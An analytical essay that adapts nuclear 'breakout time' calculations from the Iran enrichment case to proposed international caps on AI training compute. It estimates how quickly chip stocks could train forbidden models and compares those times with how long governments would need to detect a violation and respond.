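# Breakout Time and Covert AI Development under International Compute Caps

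## The nuclear idea of breakout time and how a compute cap works

Breakout time is the time a state would need to reach a prohibited capability after deciding to break a limit on a dangerous technology. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it usually means the time needed to produce enough material for one bomb. It became widely known during the negotiations that led to the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Some writers on AI policy now apply the idea to a compute cap, which is an agreed limit on the computing power used to train an AI model or on the specialised chips that a party may hold or connect. They ask how long a state or firm that abandoned the cap would need to build the system it forbids. No such cap is in force, so nobody can answer from experience, but the nuclear case provides a worked-out method and a record of how that method fared.

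### From centrifuges to months

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a nuclear explosion. Almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Fuel for power plants usually contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapons-grade material at least 90%. Gas centrifuges separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. A former coordinator at the US National Nuclear Security Administration explained in Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* that the machines that reach 5% can also reach 90%, depending on how the operator runs them. A state that accepts a limit on enrichment can therefore still own the equipment needed to break it.

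The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks what states do with nuclear material, uses a standard amount called the "significant quantity". This is roughly the amount at which inspectors can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For highly enriched uranium, it is 25 kg of uranium-235, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

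Specialists count the effort of enrichment in separative work units, or SWU, which measure how much sorting of the two isotopes a plant has done. Each type of centrifuge has a rating in SWU per year. Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, did the sum shortly before the 2015 agreement in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. He put the work needed to get from natural uranium to one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium at about 5,000 SWU. Iran was then running some 9,000 IR-1s, its first-generation centrifuge. At one SWU per machine per year:

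5,000 SWU ÷ (9,000 machines × 1 SWU a year) ≈ 0.56 years, or a little under seven months.

The latest IR-1s achieved one SWU a year, but Heinonen gave a range of 0.75 to 1 for the installed machines as a whole. The Wisconsin Project, which tracks Iran's programme through IAEA reports, calculated an average of 0.79 from production data at Natanz, the main enrichment plant. At that rate, Heinonen's estimate of seven months would become nearly eight and a half. The Wisconsin Project still estimated 6.8 months, close to Heinonen's figure, because it assumed a smaller bomb that takes about 4,000 SWU.

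Iran could start from enriched uranium, though, and most of the sorting comes early in enrichment. Ignoring losses, 1,000 atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. Enriching to 3.67% means discarding some 800 atoms of uranium-238. At 19.75% only about 35 atoms remain, and reaching 90% means discarding fewer than 30 more. Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute published the corresponding figures in 2021, from a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. The last two columns of the table below scale them to one significant quantity and to the same 9,000 machines at one SWU a year each.

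| Starting material | SWU per kg of 90% uranium | SWU for one significant quantity | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711%) | 170.4 | about 4,700 | 6.3 months |
| 3.67% enriched | 63.3 | about 1,760 | 2.3 months |
| 19.75% enriched | 17.7 | about 490 | 20 days |

Published estimates that start from uranium enriched to about 3.5% are both above and below the middle row. Heinonen estimated three months and the Wisconsin Project 1.6 months, partly because the Wisconsin Project assumed that Iran would leave more uranium-235 in the waste, which uses up feedstock faster but requires less enrichment work. Either way, the stockpile matters as much as the centrifuges. The physicists Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser, quoted by the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), described low-enriched uranium as "stored enrichment work".

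### How the 2015 agreement bought a year, and lost it

*The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) puts Iran's breakout time before the 2013 interim deal at two to three months. American negotiators had guidance to extend it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. The former official writing in Defense One compares the quantities under negotiation to sliders, because a larger stockpile is tolerable if there are fewer centrifuges, and vice versa. Iran entered the talks with about 19,000 centrifuges and 12,000 kg of enriched uranium, some of it enriched to nearly 20%. The negotiators settled on 5,060 operating IR-1 centrifuges, a stockpile of 300 kg and an enrichment ceiling of 3.67%.

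The one-year breakout time can be reconstructed from the centrifuges' output. At 0.79 SWU each per year, 5,060 centrifuges do about 4,000 SWU of work in a year, which is enough for one bomb by the Wisconsin Project's estimate. But the same machines would need only 2.9 months if Iran could feed them enough low-enriched uranium. One bomb takes about 1,050 kg of it, and in November 2015 Iran had some 8,300 kg ready for use, so a limit on centrifuges alone would have left a breakout time of about three months. The 300 kg stockpile limit ruled out this faster route, and the enrichment ceiling ruled out the even faster one that starts with uranium enriched to 20%.

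The cap on operating centrifuges was set to expire after ten years and the stockpile limit after fifteen, according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D: Understanding Breakout Calculations*. Better centrifuges could also shorten the breakout time. Heinonen cited estimates that Iran's experimental models might be ten to twenty times as efficient as the IR-1, though he thought it would take at least three years to get them working on a semi-industrial scale.

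The agreement did not last long enough for its end dates to matter much. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits in steps, announcing each one. By June 2020 it was enriching to 4.5% with more than 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred advanced machines, and it held 1,088 kg of enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association put breakout time at three to six months. In 2021 Henderson calculated that cascades rated at 6,000 SWU a year, fed with 19.75% uranium, could in theory produce enough for a bomb every month.

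By late 2024 Iran had a stock of uranium enriched to 60%. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) estimated that breakout would still have taken Iran about five and a half months if it had started from natural uranium alone. Under the agreement's limits the same start would have taken about a year, so the centrifuges Iran had added since then cut the time by more than six months, and the enriched stock cut it further. The IAEA's last count was 440.9 kg at 60%, which the Associated Press (2025) reported as enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have lost track of the material since Israel struck Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The Associated Press reported that in February 2026 the agency could not give the stock's size, composition or whereabouts, and without that information any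 estimate of Iran's breakout time is a guess.

### What is wrong with the number

Supporters and opponents of the agreement both criticised the figure, for opposite reasons. The Arms Control Association, which favoured the agreement, complained that breakout time makes the danger look closer than it is, because people mistake it for the time needed to build a working weapon. It covers only the time needed to produce enough uranium gas for one. Iran would then have to turn the gas into metal, shape the core, assemble the device and fit it to a missile. Former US officials have estimated that these steps would take about a year, and an Israeli assessment leaked in 2020 put them at about two years. FPRI's essay of February 2015, which opposed the deal then taking shape, argued that the figure made the deal look better than it was, partly because Iran could bring spare centrifuges left intact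 back into service within the year that the calculation treats as fixed.

They did agree that no sensible government would rush to build a single bomb. An untested weapon is a poor deterrent, and a test would use up the only one. FPRI distinguishes "nominal" breakout time, for one bomb's worth of material, from "effective" breakout time, for enough to be reasonably sure of getting a usable weapon. Two or three bombs' worth takes two or three times the work.

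Other simplifications can make the estimate too short or too long. The calculations assume that the centrifuges perform perfectly, which Henderson considered unlikely even without sabotage, and every centrifuge that breaks lengthens the real time. The real time could also be shorter, if a bomb needs less material than assumed. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument that the IAEA's significant quantities for weapons-usable material are about eight times too high. Enrichment work is proportional to the amount of product, so if that were right, Heinonen's seven months would shrink to less than one. A published breakout time is therefore an estimate for one stated bomb and one stated set of machines, and should not be read as a safe lower bound.

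A state's capacity to build a weapon also does not show whether it intends to build one. Iran's breakout time fell by half or more between 2019 and 2020, but over the same period the US State Department judged that Iran was not carrying out the key work of designing a weapon.

The most serious gap in breakout time is that it leaves out secret sites. Analysts calculate it for a state that uses all its known machines and material, in places where inspectors would notice at once. American intelligence agencies thought that Iran, if it ever decided to build a bomb, would more likely use undeclared facilities. Arms controllers call this route "sneakout" and keep "breakout" for the open dash. Moniz, the US energy secretary at the time of the deal, wrote in 2020 that a rush to a bomb can be as secret as possible or as fast as possible, but not both. A secret plant is smaller and slower than the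 declared ones, but its owner may have years to run it. Heinonen lists programmes that outsiders missed for a long time, among them the Soviet centrifuge programme and North Korea's advanced enrichment plant. He also describes a mixed route, in which Iran would make low-enriched uranium openly and finish the job at a small hidden site. The one-year figure gave no protection against sneakout, so the agreement relied on inspections for that.

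### What a compute cap would limit

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses "compute" to mean the chips, data centres and electricity that an AI developer runs. Training a model consists of a vast number of arithmetic operations, each called a FLOP, that adjust its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Training compute is the total number of FLOP, and a chip's speed is its FLOP per second. FLOP correspond closely to separative work in enrichment, and chips to centrifuges. In both cases, dividing the total work by the rate gives the time needed. Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing speed. Like centrifuges, chips are dual-use, because those that serve a developer's customers can also train its next model. Whoever holds a finished model's weights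 can train it further, so a model that still exists after a cap takes effect is also stored work.

A cap can apply to a single training run, to a cluster of connected chips, or to everything a party owns. The most detailed proposal for the first two kinds of cap comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. This limit is tight. By the paper's figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which was already out, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The agreement would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000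 in 2025.

Rodriguez and Cox describe Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which governments use tradable permits to limit growth in the total stock of compute to one doubling a year.

These limits affect breakout time differently. A cap on training runs, like Iran's 3.67% enrichment ceiling, restricts how far the work may go but leaves the equipment in place. A party that complied could still own a million chips and use them all on the day it left the agreement. The cluster limit mostly guards against sneakout, since it forces large groups of chips into places where inspectors can watch them. Only a limit on the total stock of chips slows breakout itself, as the limit of 5,060 centrifuges did. Breakout time keeps shrinking if that stock keeps growing. In Gan's illustrative model, where compute doubles every six months, a trailing country needs 12 months to catch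 up with a leader that has paused, but only 5.7 months two years into the pause.

The comparison with uranium is imperfect. *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 post that proposes modeling an AI pause on the Iran agreement, points out that AI models already help their developers build the next ones, whereas a half-finished stock of enriched uranium does not speed up production of the rest. It adds that Iran had no bomb when it signed, while a large and poorly monitored stock of AI chips exists today. A significant quantity has stayed at 25 kg, but Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) warn in *How to Catch a GPU* that the compute needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, which would bring more actors within reach of a violation.

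The distinction between breakout and sneakout carries over to AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes undeclared use of declared clusters from use of undeclared clusters. The first corresponds to breakout, even if the violator tries to disguise it for a while, because others know the chips exist and can count them. The second is sneakout, and to estimate it, outsiders have to guess how many chips are hidden.

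International proposals for governing compute are still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and they depend on technical tools, such as reliable on-chip metering, that are not ready. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). In November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Reuters' report on the pledge, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention a limit on compute.

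## What counts as a breakout, and how much time others need to respond

Analysts could calculate Iran's breakout time because they had agreed on an endpoint, roughly one bomb's worth of uranium. AI breakout has no agreed endpoint. Writers on the subject use several, and a party with a given set of chips may be very close to one of them and years away from another.

### Candidate endpoints

The cap is the easiest endpoint to measure. By this definition, a breakout is complete when a training run passes the permitted number of FLOP, which inspectors can estimate from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. But the proposed caps vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals with strict limits, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Chips that needed one day to reach the lowest limit would need about two years and nine months to reach the highest.

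Passing a cap is also a poor measure of danger. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, and they set their limit low for that reason. A violator could therefore cross it quickly and still be far from having such capabilities. A model could also become dangerous without passing the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 4 × 10^24 in three years. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that reasoning models can gain new capabilities by using more compute when they answer questions, without any new training run.

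Another possible endpoint is a model as good as the best one that existed before the cap. Evaluators could measure this by giving both models the same tasks. The breakout time is zero for a party that still has the old model, so this endpoint only makes sense for parties that were behind, or if everyone has deleted their best models. Gan models a version of this in which the follower country starts six months behind the leader but takes twelve months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from what the leader has already discovered, and it has less left to learn from the leader as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months.

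In one run of Gan's model, whose figures are only illustrative, a follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and overtakes the waiting leader. The leader then restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Whether the follower's breakout counts as a success therefore depends on whether the endpoint is reaching the old frontier or being the first to build that AI.

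Some endpoints concern what a model lets people do, and the most commonly feared of these is decisive help with mass-casualty weapons, such as an engineered virus. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* mentions tests of how much a model would increase access to such weapons, though someone would still have to judge how much help is decisive. A model could reach this endpoint long before it matched human experts at everything else, so the breakout time would be shorter. If a permitted model has already reached it, there is no breakout time left, and a cap on training comes too late. Scher and colleagues accept this, and say that an agreement would then have to control running models as well as training them.

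The automation of AI research is harder to pin down, because it happens by degrees. Evaluators could measure the share of a developer's research done without people, or choose a milestone. Gan's model has two milestones, a system that automates machine learning engineering and a later one that surpasses human scientists. Developers working at full speed take 18 months to get from the first to the second, so choosing the later milestone adds that much to the estimate. The earlier one may be the better trigger for an alarm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, raises the possibility that once such systems exist, breakout times will be very short even for a party with little compute.

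Decisive strategic advantage is the endpoint closest to what governments fear from each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides it into two levels. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could also defeat their nuclear forces. No test of a model alone could measure either level, because the result depends on the rivals' defences. This endpoint gives the longest estimate of breakout time, since the violator must first turn the model into working weapons, much as Iran would have had to turn uranium gas into a warhead. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also warns that rivals may be tempted to act before it is too late, so a crisis would probably start well before any state gained such an advantage.

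The choice of endpoint is open to abuse. Someone who wants an agreement to look safe can quote the time to decisive advantage, while an opponent of the agreement can quote the time to exceed the FLOP limit, and both figures may be correct for the same chips.

### The response clock

Breakout time is only useful in comparison with response time, which has four parts. Others must detect that something is wrong. They must then attribute it, which means establishing what happened and who is responsible. Next they must decide what to do, and finally their action must take effect. An agreement gives enough warning if:

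breakout time > detection + attribution + decision + effective action + a margin for error

Breakout time and the time others need to respond both start when the violator decides to break the agreement, which may be long before the first visible act. A developer could first write the code, collect the data and test methods in small permitted runs, and all of that time counts towards the detection delay.

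Detection and attribution may take a day in an open breakout, but could take most of the available time in a secret one. Daley writes that if a regime discovers a run only after the violator has trained and copied the model, it provides "information, not a warning". Attribution is difficult because one data centre can serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes, and a violator can spread a run across several firms or countries.

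Which actions are effective depends on the endpoint. In Gan's model, the leader responds to a violation by restarting its own programme, which may be enough if the danger is falling behind. Restarting would not help against a model that can design a virus. Others would then have to stop the training or keep the violator from using the model. Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions, then escalating to disrupting the project if necessary. Sanctions that take years to work fail the condition, however quickly governments impose them. Response has received less attention than detection. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the enforcement measures in eight proposals, but their own analysis ends at detection.

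### What nuclear inspectors aim for

The IAEA has used numerical targets for detection since the late 1970s. It bases them on "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the finished metal parts of a bomb. The calculation assumes that the state has already built the facilities, tested the process and assembled the non-nuclear components. The values below are from the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary. The detection goals apply to states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear material or activity, and it could allow longer ones for other states.

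| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The IAEA kept the conversion times in its 2022 glossary but gave no general figures for timeliness. It now sets performance targets in a separate plan for each state.

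In a 2005 paper for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, Thomas Cochran criticised the older goals. He thought 7 to 10 days was a realistic time for turning metal into weapon components, since by his reckoning Los Alamos had made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. A state could then finish its components about three weeks before the one-month goal required detection. He also considered a month far too short for diplomatic pressure to work, because the agency's staff would not have time to write a report for its Board of Governors and get it to the UN Security Council.

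Cochran's second complaint applies directly to AI. If inspectors set their detection goal equal to the breakout time, they leave no time for attribution, decision or action. The goal should be the breakout time minus those three delays and the margin. If the result is close to zero, no inspection schedule can make the agreement work, and the agreement needs a longer breakout time.

A detection goal also needs a probability. The IAEA has used 90% as a high chance of detection and 20% as a low one for some of its checks. In Gan's model, a 32% chance of detecting a secret advance in time is just enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a party that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time. Raising the chance of detection to 90% would take six times as much monitoring by his formula, which is more than three times the amount either country in the example would be willing to pay for. The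 model shows that monitoring can be good enough to deter cheating without reliably giving warning, though the ratios are only illustrative because Gan assumed the payoffs and monitoring costs.

### A worked example

Suppose that detection takes three months, attribution one month and effective action two, and that governments need either six months or two weeks to decide. These delays are invented for the example, though the two-week decision has a precedent. *The Scramble*, a September 2026 essay on managing advanced AI, notes that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasted thirteen days and that a group of about fifteen people made the key decisions.

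| Step | Slow decision (months) | Fast decision (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 | 3 |
| Attribution | 1 | 1 |
| Decision | 6 | 0.5 |
| Effective action | 2 | 2 |
| Response time | 12 | 6.5 |

Gan's catch-up times can stand in for the breakout time. At the start of his pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, and the slow response takes just as long. A year later, the follower needs only 8.6 months because compute has kept growing. The slow response is then more than three months late, while the fast one has about two months to spare. Better inspections would not make the slow response fast enough, because it would take nine months even with instant detection. After two years, the follower needs 5.7 months, and both responses are too late.

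A fixed rule for inspectors has the same weakness. In Gan's example, a secret advance begins a year into the pause and inspectors detect it ten months later. They have met a one-year detection standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the detection.

Responding to a disputed training run would probably take longer than thirteen days. Daley recalls the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, in which Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much doubt was acceptable, and the governments settled for a treaty that left out underground tests. Arguments over ambiguous evidence of AI training could also drag on, particularly if some officials do not want to act. In Daley's reference case, the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences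 will be, which would leave less to decide once a breakout begins.

### A target of two to three years

The September 2026 proposal to model an AI pause on the Iran agreement calls for a pause that guarantees a breakout time of at least two to three years. The two endpoints for breakout are AI that improves itself with full autonomy and AI that can be used for biological attacks on people. The author chose such a long period because AI progress is harder to predict than uranium enrichment, so the true breakout time could be much shorter than the calculated one. The goal is to be confident of at least one real year. The author would rather have a three-year estimate that turns out to be one year than a one-year estimate that turns out to be four months.

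The argument for a large margin is sound, but only the top of the proposed range passes the author's own test. Both of the author's examples involve an error of a factor of three, which would turn a two-year estimate into eight months.

A factor of three is not especially cautious either. Published estimates of Iran's breakout time starting from low-enriched uranium differed by nearly a factor of two, even though the physics of enrichment is well understood. In AI, a single invention can change breakout time by more than that. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2. If a violator secretly had an improvement of that size, and training was the only step that took time, three years would become five months.

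The one-year minimum has a weaker basis. The author admits that it is somewhat arbitrary and defends it partly by pointing out that many organisations hold their top-level meetings once a year. Adding up the delays would be a better method. In the example above, one real year is just enough for a response with a slow decision, while governments that had settled their procedure in advance could respond in less time.

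The target would also be hard to reach from where AI stands. The author guessed in September 2026 that developers were only one or two years from fully autonomous self-improvement at the current pace. If so, freezing AI at its present level would probably not be enough, and under the proposal states might have to destroy some existing models or hold fewer chips.

### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

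The last stretch can be quick with both uranium enrichment and AI, but with uranium a known formula can be used to calculate how much effort remains. With AI, the improved models help with the remaining research, and nobody has a reliable formula for how much they help. In Gan's calibration, the first half of the capability gain between his two milestones takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Inspectors who caught a violator halfway through that gain would have about three months left to act, compared with nine if progress were steady. The calibration assumes this acceleration, so it is not evidence that real progress would speed up this much, but any estimate that assumes a constant speed could badly overstate the time left.

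Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke their agreement might succeed before others could stop it, because the agreement allows these chips to remain. They estimate that a violator might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if states dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. They still chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on verification and the will to enforce the agreement.

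The most awkward difference from nuclear breakout is that a violator may pass the endpoint before anyone recognises it. An inspector can measure how far a uranium sample is from 90% enrichment at any stage. Scher and colleagues point out that there is no reliable method for predicting when an AI system will develop dangerous capabilities. Evaluators can test a model once it exists, but if it is dangerous, the violator already has it and can copy the weights to other sites. The event that triggers a response should therefore come well before the endpoint used to calculate breakout time. A FLOP limit works better as that trigger than as a measure of danger, because a large training run needs so many chips and so much power that it can leave evidence before the model is finished.

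## How long an existing chip stock takes to train a forbidden model

The time a set of chips needs to train a model comes from the same division that Heinonen used for Iran's centrifuges:

training time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

Peak speed is the most FLOP per second that a chip can perform on paper. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chip achieves in a real run, where it often waits for data from memory or from other chips. An H100 working with 16-bit numbers peaks at about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and 40% utilisation leaves about 4 × 10^14. For a model that takes 10^26 FLOP and a stock of 100,000 H100s:

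10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

With 10,000 chips the run takes about 290 days, and with 500,000 about six.

The 40% is on the generous side. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% for the main training of recent Chinese models, which ran on a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. At those rates, 100,000 chips need 33 to 78 days. A developer can shorten this by using 8-bit numbers, which roughly double a chip's peak speed. The number of chips is also uncertain. In *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, most of the 90% intervals for sales estimates span a factor of about two. The database also counts chips on delivery, which may be months before their owner has them running.

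### The largest training runs in 2026

A run of 10^26 FLOP is no longer especially large. As of mid-2026, the largest run with a published estimate was xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI has almost certainly passed that. It trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, and *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that this was its largest run yet.

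OpenAI described the run by the chips it used, so outsiders have to estimate the FLOP. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*, the chips were Nvidia's Grace Blackwell model. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists a building with 50,000 of these chips as equivalent to 127,000 H100s, so 100,000 would be equivalent to about 250,000. If they ran for 100 days at 40% utilisation, they performed about 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or nearly twice that in 8-bit. The 100 days are a guess. An estimate of 10^27 could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, but it is a better guide to training runs in late 2026 than Grok 4.

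The long-run trend gives a higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Grok 4's release in July 2025, training compute would reach 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. The table applies the formula to each of these figures, assuming each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second.

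| Training compute (FLOP) | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 500,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 290 days | 29 days | 6 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 4 years | 145 days | 29 days | 14 days |
| 10^27 (rough estimate for Astra) | 8 years | 290 days | 58 days | 29 days |
| 5 × 10^27 (trend for end of 2026) | 40 years | 4 years | 290 days | 145 days |

Training runs that last several years are unrealistic. A developer who waits can use better chips and methods, so a slow run that starts today may finish after a fast one that starts later. In an older report on the limits of scaling, Epoch AI assumed that training runs would last two to nine months. By that standard, a party with only 10,000 H100-equivalents could not repeat the largest runs of 2026 using that year's methods.

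A party with a million chips could do so in about a month, and single sites of that size now exist. The Abilene site reached an estimated 1.02 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts SpaceXAI's site in Memphis at 1.11 million. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If the forbidden model is any model above the 10^24 FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues propose, 100,000 chips reach that limit in seven hours.

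### Everything that is not the final run

The formula assumes one uninterrupted run on chips that are already connected. Whether a violator starts with such chips depends mostly on what the cap allowed. It can quickly move chips to training if they were serving customers in a large data centre, but it must first install and connect them if they were in storage or spread over many small sites. At Abilene, the first racks arrived in June 2025 in a nearly finished building, and that building, the site's first, was fully running with its 50,000 chips about three months later, in late September.

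Starting from bare ground takes longer, because the site also needs power and cooling. The first building at Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to operation. In Memphis, SpaceXAI installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi and had 278,000 H100-equivalents running within eight months of clearing the land.

Developers usually spend more on experiments than on the final training run. Denain and Wu compared three developers' spending on computing for research and development with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in total, including about $500 million on final runs. Most of the rest went to testing ideas at various scales, generating artificial training data, and training models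 it never released.

Developers use so much compute on experiments because finding a mistake through a large run wastes far more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that a developer wants to be sure the method is right before committing to a long run. Many methods that work in a small model fail in a large one, so developers test at several sizes. Every promising idea that fails uses chip time that the final model's FLOP count doesn't include.

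Denain and Wu point out that their shares measure spending, and that experiments perform fewer FLOP per dollar because chips stand idle between jobs. Spending is the more useful measure for breakout time because a reserved chip is unavailable for other work even when idle. A stock of a million H100-equivalents takes 29 days to complete a final run of 10^27 FLOP. The rest of the project takes a little over three months if that run uses 23% of the project's chip time, or about nine months if it uses 10%.

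A violator may be able to skip many of these experiments, either because it ran them before the cap took effect or because it can copy a method that others have shown to work. Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies behind the frontier save on experiments in this way. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

A violator that copied the scale of a training run but not its methods could perform 10^27 FLOP on schedule and still miss the capability it wanted. Transformer reports that xAI gave Grok 4 more data in its main training than any earlier model had received, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked improvements the other companies had made.

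Post-training also adds time. Epoch AI found that the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason has grown much faster than the initial training. It uses chips inefficiently because the model spends much of the time generating answers, and Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20% utilisation. If a fifth of the 10^27 FLOP goes to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest runs at 40%, the million chips need 46 days instead of 29.

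Testing comes next. OpenAI delayed Astra to add safety tests. A violator in a hurry might skip those, but it would still have to check that the model can do what it was built for.

The table below combines these steps for a violator that holds a million H100-equivalents and wants to train a model on the scale of Astra. The times for the main run come from the formula, at utilisations of 40, 25 and 15%. The slow figure for experiments is based on OpenAI's spending, and the slow figure for connecting chips is based on Abilene. The other entries are assumptions.

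| Step | Fast (months) | Middle (months) | Slow (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the chips | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Experiments and trial runs | 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| Main training run | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Post-training and testing | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 6 | 17.5 |

The estimate is two months to a year and a half, with about six months in the middle. The slow case would take even longer if a main run failed and had to restart. Some steps could overlap, since a developer can run experiments while it installs the rest of its chips. The fast column matters most for the response times discussed earlier, and it describes a violator that prepared well and kept its chips connected. With 100,000 chips, the main run alone would take at least ten months.

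### How fast the requirement falls

All these figures are based on 2026 training methods, but the compute needed for a given capability falls each year as algorithms and training data improve. Researchers estimate the rate of decline by comparing models of different ages that score about the same on tests, and their estimates differ greatly.

Anson Ho's best guess, in a February 2026 review of the evidence for Epoch AI, was that the requirement falls by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true factor lies between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates a factor of 60, while Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6. The table shows how each rate would change the 290 days that 100,000 chips need for 10^27 FLOP.

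| Yearly reduction | Estimate from | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach | 180 days | 71 days |
| 3× | several older studies | 96 days | 11 days |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 60× | MIRI | 5 days | 2 minutes |

The two-minute figure is too uncertain to plan around, because the rates behind it describe recent years and may not last for three more. Ho was uneasy even about a factor of 10 a year, which would add up to a millionfold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, though the two models' designs are not very different.

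The sources disagree partly about what to count. Gundlach holds data and model size fixed, which leaves out gains from better data. Ho suspects that these gains make up much of the total. MIRI tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least training compute, and combines the levels using subjective weights. MIRI's measure is more relevant to a violator trying to match an existing model, but it may not hold for one trying to build something new.

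Even the estimates that agree may do so by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply algorithmic progress by a factor of three or four a year: a study of training compute, an estimate based on the falling price of using open models, and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Researchers also dispute how much the gains depend on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared modern transformers with LSTMs, the design they replaced. In one comparison that Ho describes, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers accounted for 72% of the measured progress at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data.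 On this account, the progress came mostly from applying two discoveries at ever larger scale, rather than from a stream of new ones.

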